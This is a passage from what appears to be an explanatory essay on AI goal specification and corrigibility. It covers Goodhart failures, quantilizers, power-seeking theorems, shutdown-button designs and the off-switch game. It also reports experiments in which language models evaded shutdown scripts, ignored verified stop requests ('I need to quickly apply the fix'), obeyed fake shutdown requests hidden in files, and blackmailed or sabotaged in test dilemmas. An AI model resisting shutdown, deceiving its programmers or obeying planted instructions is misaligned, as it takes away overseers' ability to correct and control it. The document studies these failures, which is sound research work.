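Their bound on information implies that a very capable agent with too crude a goal will cause a catastrophe. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Its baseline is an even mixture of the best policies anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the designer's preferences. If these policies sometimes differ in value, some proxy pursued at some level of pressure does better than the baseline, however few bits the designer supplies.

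The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will help, or determine which λ to use. A little pressure raises the true value if the goal and the true value are positively correlated across the options in the base distribution. This correlation is slightly negative in the four-state railway world and positive in the larger one, which is why the true value rose at first only in the larger one.

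Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail for another reason. They treat the proxy as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose that under the base policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A new policy differs only in raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1 per cent. This adds about 15 points to the average proxy reward, and the divergence that the penalty measures is about 0.15. If the policy instead raises the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003. It can therefore gain a large proxy reward with almost no penalty and no change in true value. If the errors were light-tailed,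 with a chance of e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, either change would add about 10 points, but with a divergence of about 10.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing it then raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. They find a similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for an agent that picks at random among options above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the base average. By "catastrophic Goodhart" they mean this loss of any benefit from optimization, which is much milder than a disaster.

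Tests on two open reward models mostly suggested light tails, although one result was ambiguous. The researchers scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then searched for texts that scored unusually high on the larger model. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 or 0.03 points of reward. They couldn't search every possible text, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

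Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. Suppose middling answers get scores that are very noisy but right on average, while very good and very bad answers get exact scores. The highest scores will then go mostly to lucky middling answers. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between the error and the true value explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward fall as training continued. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards may get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

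### Aiming for enough

A group of summer fellows at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed what they wanted from designs that don't fully maximize. The agent's actions should still seem sane to a human observer when its goal is flawed. It should also perform well as measured by its goal, even at low power. An agent that could save everyone from a supervolcano but saves only the people of New York City fails this requirement. More computing power should improve the agent's results and never make a safe agent unsafe. The fellows also wanted solutions that don't look extreme, tolerance of small errors in the goal, and some way for the agent to notice when its own reasoning has gone wrong. They warned that there may be no design that satisfies the whole list.

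Quantilizers do fairly well on sanity at high power, because extra computing power improves the ranking without changing the factor 1/q. But the hidden harm from the base actions can still rise. For example, a person's careless typing is harmless on an ordinary keyboard but can be dangerous on one that controls a power grid.

Aspiration-based agents, which Jobst Heitzig and others study in the SatisfIA project, don't maximize a goal. The agent instead tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, such as four apples. In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market and buy either three or six apples. It meets the target of four on average by buying three with probability 2/3 and six with probability 1/3. If it takes an unreliable bus instead, it has a 2/3 chance of arriving, so it can expect between two and four apples. Suppose it takes the bus with a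 target of three, which is halfway along that range. If it arrives, it resets its target to 4.5, halfway between three and six. If it doesn't, it gets none, so the average is still three.

An agent can always hit the target in expectation if its model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. But a policy that hits the target on average can still be disastrous. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. The proposed agent therefore mixes moderate actions. Usually many policies hit the target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much they change the environment.

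This removes the incentive behind the extreme plans in the cauldron example, because an agent whose target is a 99 per cent chance of a full cauldron gains nothing by raising the chance further. Such an agent could still harm people who get in its way. For example, an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may find that the surest plan is to prevent anyone from switching it off. Much of the safety then depends on the extra criteria, which somebody also has to specify correctly.

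### Where the limit sits and who keeps it there

A limit can be built into the goal itself or into how hard the agent pursues it. A writer for the research organisation Forethought describes a limit of the first kind, risk aversion, in which each extra unit of resources adds less to the score. Suppose an AI's score is the square root of the resources it gets. It can accept one unit as payment for revealing evidence that it is misaligned, or attempt a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 units. The payment scores 1 and the takeover has an expected score of about 0.3, so the AI takes the payment. If the score rose in proportion to resources, the takeover's expected score would be 10, and the AI would attempt it. The risk-averse AI still maximizes its expected score, so the limit doesn't conflict with its goal, but it would also choose a takeover that was nearly certain to succeed.

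A quantilizer's limit is part of the agent and doesn't depend on the odds of success in this way. But LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than a practical one, and the Forethought writer considers it an open problem how to train one. Cross and colleagues nevertheless cite quantilizers as the kind of design their results favour.

Someone also has to keep the limit in place as systems improve. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers now limit optimization with base-policy penalties and by stopping training early. They also note that constraints on capability reduce the value a system can produce. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to loosen the limit at each step, and the measured score will usually seem to justify it. If only the developer's restraint maintains the limit, there is little reason to excuse a goal that fails the omnipotence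 test. The case for excusing it is stronger if the limit is part of the design, outsiders can check its setting, and the system has no reason to remove it from itself or from any successor it builds.

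## Will a system with this goal accept correction and shutdown?

A limit on optimization or an off switch helps only while the system leaves it in place, and most goals give a system a reason to remove it. Suppose a system scores one point per paperclip and expects to make a million more. Shutdown would prevent it from earning those points, so it expects a higher score from preventing shutdown if doing so means giving up fewer than a million clips. Survival helps the system achieve its goal even though the goal doesn't mention it. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

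Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply this reasoning to changes of goal in *Corrigibility*. Suppose a system has the goal of making paperclips, but its programmers wanted staples and try to correct the mistake. A system that makes staples makes few paperclips, so the correction scores low under the current goal. The system may gain by pretending to pursue staples until its programmers can no longer stop it.

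### How many goals have this problem?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory of how common such incentives are. An agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward that depends on its state. In the main example, the agent starts at a junction. One move shuts it down for good, another leads to a room with one place where it can stay, and a third leads to a room with two such places.

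If an agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, shutdown is optimal only when no other state it could stay in has a higher reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for any list of rewards, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three quarters of the possible orders in which the rewards can be assigned to the states. The fraction can be much higher when a running agent has more options. In the video game Pac-Man, dying at once may be optimal for only one reward function in a million.

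Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. But the move that leads to more power isn't always the best one. In one of their environments, it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

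These theorems cover agents that see the whole state of a finite world and follow exactly optimal policies. They also give equal weight to every reordering of the rewards, although designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, then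 counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad also imagines that he could help an old lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most reorderings of his own values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make him likely to have had such values.

Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but says we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. He expects the idea to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

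Thorstad's objection is strong against predictions about agents whose goals are unknown. It matters less for a formal goal, because a critic can read the goal and work out whether shutdown lowers the expected score. Shutdown clearly lowers it when the score is a count of paperclips. Thorstad is right that an agent that also values human welfare might accept shutdown, but someone has to write that value into the goal.

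### Five requirements and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes. They study the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button and list five requirements for its goal.

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
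2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Penalties for tampering don't meet the requirements on the list. The agent would still gain from staying on, so it would look for ways of influencing people that the definition of tampering didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

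A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work either. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its normal work, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and jamming the button lowers its score by 1 point. If shutdown earns c points, leaving the button alone is worth 80 + 0.2c and jamming it is worth 99. The agent therefore jams the button if c is below 95. If c is above 100, it presses the button itself. A value between 95 and 100 avoids both problems, but only while the agent expects about 100 points from its work. If it finds a way to earn 1,000, it will jam the button.

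Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically.

1. Let U_N score normal work and U_S score how properly the agent shuts down.
2. For each action a that the agent could take before anyone decides about the button, calculate the expected U_N if nobody presses it.
3. Calculate the expected U_S if somebody does.
4. Take the difference:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

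5. Give the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

If normal work is worth 100 points and a proper shutdown is worth 1, a correction of 99 is added after a press, so the agent expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore won't give up even 0.01 points to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the agent can't change the correction, so it does best by shutting down properly.

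This satisfies the first requirement, but Soares and colleagues found serious failures elsewhere. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Including code that stops the machines on a shutdown command would lower its score for normal work by 0.1. Without that code, the machines would keep running after a shutdown command, which has a value of −1,000 under U_S. But the correction rises to cancel this penalty. The agent expects 100 without the code and 99.9 with it, so it leaves the code out. It will never give up any of its expected score, however little, to keep its successors under control.

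In another of their examples, the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it only watches the toss. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so the expected normal score without a press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same expected score after a press, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

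Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating what would have happened without a press might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem is harder, because an agent can't devote resources to staying correctable if it acts exactly like a normal maximizer until the press. Armstrong's version avoids that failure but makes the agent take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs. Defining U_S is also difficult, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby if the system is halfway through constructing a building.

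*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) drops the third requirement and considers making shutdown the system's goal. The button would have to work, because a system that was still running after pressing it might gather resources to make sure the press had registered. The approach could be a useful backup to other methods, but a system with this goal could also cause trouble so that people switch it off.

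### The off-switch game

Utility indifference assumes that the agent knows its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, shut itself down, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

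Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good. Waiting for such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, since the robot learns from their choice whether the action is good.

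Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. Waiting is still better than switching off if e is below about 43 per cent.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
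|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

When the system is 99 per cent confident that an action is good, a person who never makes mistakes adds only 0.2 points by preventing the rare bad action. A person who errs even 2 per cent of the time blocks enough good actions to cancel this gain. As the system learns what people want, it becomes more confident, while people keep making mistakes at roughly the same rate. Eventually the system does better, by its own estimate, if it ignores them.

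Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the best alternative. π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the incentive to wait shrinks with it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

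A system should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But ignoring the switch is dangerous when the system is overconfident. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20 and switching off 0. The system is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, but such actions are good only 60 per cent of the time, and the person who can switch it off errs 5 per cent of the time. The system acts, which is worth −2 on average, whereas waiting for the person's decision would have been worth 5.3.

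Designers could keep the system more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from. They also note that if the system can learn about people's preferences in other ways, it might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

Soares and colleagues raise the more basic objection that uncertainty covers only the questions the designers left open. Suppose they tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it unsure how. It might test whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would learn about the drugs from people's complaints but wouldn't conclude that its goal was wrong, so it would resist anyone who tried to stop it.

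### Putting deference first

A designer can also make a system defer regardless of what it learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with five separate objectives in strict order of priority.

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for the system switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
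3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
5. **Task reward:** the value of the work, within fixed limits.

The system maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones. For example, the weights could be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with a task reward between −1 and 1. Waiting rather than acting without approval then adds 20 points to the total. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together change the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so they never justify skipping approval.

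Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy under such weights always waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. The proof doesn't assume the person is rational, so deference doesn't weaken when the person is less rational, as it does in the off-switch game.

If the system has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned score, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example, C is 3.2 if low-impact violations always lose at least half a point before weighting. If both errors are 0.002, ε is 0.01 and the chance of a violation is at most 3.2 per cent.

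The theorem for longer tasks is much weaker than it looks. It requires the safety margins to exceed a threshold that rises with the discount factor, which is the weight the system gives a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Nayebi doesn't spell this out, but his condition can hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9, which means the system gives almost no weight to anything beyond its next move. Even with a factor of 0.1, the bound on failures over ten rounds includes a multiplier of about a billion, so it guarantees nothing unless the errors are tiny.

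Nayebi meets the requirement about successors by making every copy inherit the five objectives. If an attacker overwrites them, no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, but checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. He describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, which means collecting enough data to score truthfulness, impact and the other objectives accurately. But a system that maximizes a learned truthfulness score can exploit errors in that score, just as language models exploit errors in a reward model.

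### Leaving some comparisons open

The philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the requirement that a system rank every outcome. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem that motivates this. It concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or cause it to be pressed. The agent will prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't object to tampering as such.

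Utility indifference tries to make shutdown and continued operation equally good. Thornley instead proposes that the agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. A slight improvement to one option would break a tie, but it wouldn't create a preference between histories of different lengths. Such an agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can step on a button to delay shutdown. They measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length:

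$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the run lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, the maximum is 1 bit. A second measure, usefulness, is the share of available coins that the agent collects in a run of a given length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less productive. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 101 in a long run. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 51 coins, yet still gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The lost productivity may be acceptable in a system that could cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to justify in a program that sorts photographs.

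A goal that gives every history a number can't have Thornley's preferences, because the numbers rank long histories against short ones. Eckersley recommended leaving some comparisons between populations similarly unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lower-priority good can outweigh a higher-priority one.

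The researcher Max Harms proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be a system's only goal. Any second goal, even a kind one, gives the system some reason to resist corrections that threaten that goal. A system that aims only to keep people able to correct it would help them find its remaining flaws, so they might be able to repair a design that was nearly right. It would do other work because they asked for it. But somebody still has to define being able to correct a system, and a flawed definition could have unforeseen maxima like any other goal. How useful or harmful the system is would also depend entirely on the people in charge.

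### What happens when people tell current systems to stop?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the script and kept going in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from unclear instructions, as Thorstad argues.

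*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations by inserting shutdown requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded coding sessions and tasks. Seven models were given a tool for checking whether a request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

They also ran tests without the checking tool. In some of these, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

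| Model | Ignored a real request, with checking tool | Ignored a real request, without tool | Obeyed a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

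Models that readily obey real requests also tend to obey fake ones if they have no way to check who is asking. But a model that can check may still disobey. On recorded conversations with developers, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task first. When Kimi was told that its budget was nearly gone and that it should stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

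These models do not maximize a known formal goal, and their stated reasons may not be the real causes. The tests also measured how the models responded to a request. Other requirements, such as not manipulating the programmers, are harder to test. Still, the results fit the basic argument, since a system trained to finish tasks sometimes treats shutdown as an obstacle.

### Does the goal itself have to accept correction?

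If a goal rewards resisting correction or shutdown and safeguards only prevent that resistance, the system keeps searching for a way around the safeguards. Soares and colleagues consider this search dangerous even when the system's designers expect it to fail, and they would abandon a project that couldn't produce corrigible agents.

A more lenient approach is to judge the whole system rather than the goal alone. Nayebi's task reward would favour avoiding shutdown if it were the only objective, but the higher-priority objectives prevent this. Operators can also stop most current models by ending the program, whatever the model replies. A system that aims to preserve human power could also have its own reason to keep a pause button working. This approach is reasonable as long as the safeguards hold. They become less reliable once a system can copy itself, write its successors or control machines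 that its operators depend on, and correction and shutdown then depend more on the goal itself.

Someone could also argue that a good goal doesn't need corrigibility at all. In the off-switch game, a system that is correctly 99 per cent confident scores 9.7 by acting and about 8.9 by deferring to a person who errs 10 per cent of the time. Thorstad makes the related point that a system which cares what people want may obey an urgent request to shut down without any special training, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

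That is a good reason to expect cooperation from a system that already has roughly the right values. But people need the off switch most when the values turn out wrong, and the designers face their own version of the off-switch game when they choose whether to build a system that defers to them. If they are 60 per cent sure that their goal is good, and the stakes are the same as before, they do better with a deferential system as long as they would misjudge it no more than 43 per cent of the time. They could do without deference only if they were much surer of the goal than of their ability to notice its failures.

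### When the people in control are wrong

Deference is less valuable when people make mistakes. At 60 per cent confidence, each extra 10 percentage points of human error reduces the value of waiting by 1.4 points. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a perfectly corrigible system can do net harm. His guarantee of net benefit assumes that the overseer always switches the system off when going ahead looks worse than stopping.

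Malicious controllers are a more serious problem. A system that accepts every order and modification from its owner would help a dictator as readily as a hospital. Checking signatures can block people without a valid key, but it can't stop an authorized person who means harm or someone who has stolen the operator's key.

A bad controller can do much less with the power to shut a system down than with the power to change its goal. Wrongly shutting a system down usually destroys only the value of its work, although this could be enormous if the system runs a power grid. A controller who can change the goal can turn all the system's abilities to a new purpose. It therefore makes sense to let one operator stop a system but require several independent people to approve a change to its goal.

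A system could also refuse a harmful order and still let people switch it off. This protects the people the order would harm without giving the system a reason to resist its operators. A determined owner could retrain the system until it obeyed, so preventing that requires laws and divided control over training.

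## Can the goal be put into a trained system?

A programmer can write a goal directly into a simple chess program, which then searches for moves that score high on it. Developers instead train today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm tries the network on many examples, scores the results, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the score. A formal goal can supply that score, but the finished system may not pursue the goal.

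### Three sources of error

People often assume that a trained model does whatever its training objective rewards. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David call this the objective satisfaction assumption. It holds only if no possible function would score better than the finished model across all the situations the model meets in use. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

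$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f) - L(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{data}}) - L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

Here L is the average error in real use, so lower is better. f\* is the best possible function, f_class is the best one this kind of model can represent, f_data is the one that best fits the training data, and f̂ is the one that training produces.

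For example, a car's braking distance d grows with the square of its speed v. If we measure both as fractions of their maximum, the true rule is d = v². Suppose a model can represent only straight lines and is trained on two recorded stops, one from half speed and one from full speed. Training starts with a flat line at zero and moves steadily towards the line through the two records, but ends halfway there.

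| Function | Formula for d | Average squared error | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | v² | 0 | |
| Best straight line | v − 0.167 | 0.006 | Approximation: a straight line can't bend |
| Line through the two records | 1.5v − 0.5 | 0.033 | Estimation: two records are too few |
| Line where training stops | 0.75v − 0.25 | 0.054 | Optimization: training ended early |

A larger model reduces the approximation error, more data reduce the estimation error, and more computing power reduces the optimization error, but in practice none of them reaches zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats all three as never negative. That isn't quite right, because the optimization error can be negative when stopping early keeps a model from fitting its limited data too closely. Training 90 per cent of the way to the line through the two records would have given an average error of 0.028,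 lower than the 0.033 from going all the way. This doesn't affect the conclusion that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly.

That conclusion is weak on its own. A program that mislabels one photograph in a million violates the assumption and is still very useful. Maier, Maier and David also argue that strong optimization does harm if extreme gaps between the training objective and the true value are common enough. They treat harm as a plausible default because nobody can measure these extremes in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the gaps are large. Maier, Maier and David propose limiting optimization by stopping training early or using a less powerful model, deliberately accepting more optimization error or approximation error.

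They also mention that a system can change the situations it was trained for, a complication the formula leaves out. For example, a recommendation system can change its users' tastes so that its training data no longer describe them.

### Learning a different goal

Approximation and optimization errors usually leave a model doing the intended task imperfectly. Estimation error can be worse, because limited data may fit the intended goal and another goal equally well. The model can then learn to pursue the wrong goal very well, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

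In the classic demonstration, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network, tiny by current standards, to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the network still ran and jumped skilfully to the far right, often passing the coin on the way. The reward formula was correct throughout, but going to the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

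That fix works when designers know which two goals they need to separate, but often they don't. A vision model may learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them, and its makers may find out only when it fails to recognize an insect on a plate. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and the wrong pattern may be simpler than the right one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that such failures will persist in larger models because far more incorrect functions than correct ones fit any finite set of data. But the number of these functions is a poor guide to how often such failures will happen, because training doesn't pick a function at random.

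Goal misgeneralization also affects goals that refer to the world. If the thermometer reading and the room's temperature agree in every training example, a system trained to keep the room warm may learn to keep the reading high instead. Hibbard's agent avoids this by calculating its score from a model of the room, but a network trained only on scores may not learn to do the same.

### Does a trained system seek its reward?

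Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system without necessarily being what the system seeks. A basic method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, shows why. After the system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm updates the parameters θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

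π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the system takes that action, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that would make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The reward affects only how strongly the update reinforces what the system has just done.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, and could earn 1,000 by editing the memory that stores its score. If it never edits the memory during training, the 1,000 points never enter an update, so they cannot reinforce editing. The robot may end up valuing clean floors or full bins, and not its score. It might avoid editing the memory, much as people avoid heroin because they expect it to change what they care about. So we can't assume a trained system will behave like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box because they defined it to maximize reward.

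One reply is that some systems plan by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest, so they do aim at reward, or at least at their own estimate of it. Another is that a system may come across tampering during training, and the updates then reinforce it. This probably happened to the self-grading models that Africa and Ting trained, which could always easily give themselves a better grade. The most important reply for future systems is that developers now train a model on many kinds of task with many kinds of grader. Working out how a task will be scored, and then scoring well, earns reward on all of them, so long training may favour this strategy over a separate goal for each kind of task.

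Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that it is rare, and current models do sometimes exploit their graders. The argument also implies that training on a bad formula may produce a system much milder than the formula's highest-scoring outcome, and that training on an excellent one may produce a system that pursues something else.

### Written principles in place of a formula

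Leading developers now write principles for a model's behavior in ordinary language and train models to follow them, no longer relying on a single formula. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its version, the Model Spec, around five values: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care in its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

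Under the Spec, a model should neither follow instructions only literally nor decide privately what somebody "really" wants. It can, for example, point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. It should also support oversight and accept correction and shutdown. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It argued that it would otherwise have to settle moral questions on a very broad scale.

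Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override the guidance on side effects. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

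One option is to combine the five values into a single score. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that this works when the objectives are measurable on a common scale, stable across situations, and open to legitimate trade-offs. Passing a set of software tests comes close to meeting these conditions. But suppose an assistant's score is its helpfulness minus 5 points for each leak of private data. Any leak that adds 6 points of helpfulness then raises the score. A larger penalty only raises the amount of helpfulness needed to offset a leak, and an absolute ban on sharing private data would stop the assistant from giving a user's address to an ambulance crew. Zhou and colleagues propose that the system first determine which objectives apply, which of them it may trade off, and whose interests count. Its possible actions include asking for clarification,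 refusing, and referring the matter to a person.

Written principles still need interpretation, and developers need ways to resolve conflicts and revise the principles after failures. In Carnap's terms, developers have given up some exactness in return for similarity to what people mean by good behaviour. Two competent readers can disagree about whether a reply showed care, which they could not do about how many paperclips were made.

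### Training on reasons

Developers then have to train a model to follow the principles in situations the developers never wrote down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such misbehaviour for versions of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. A token is a word or part of a word.

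| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

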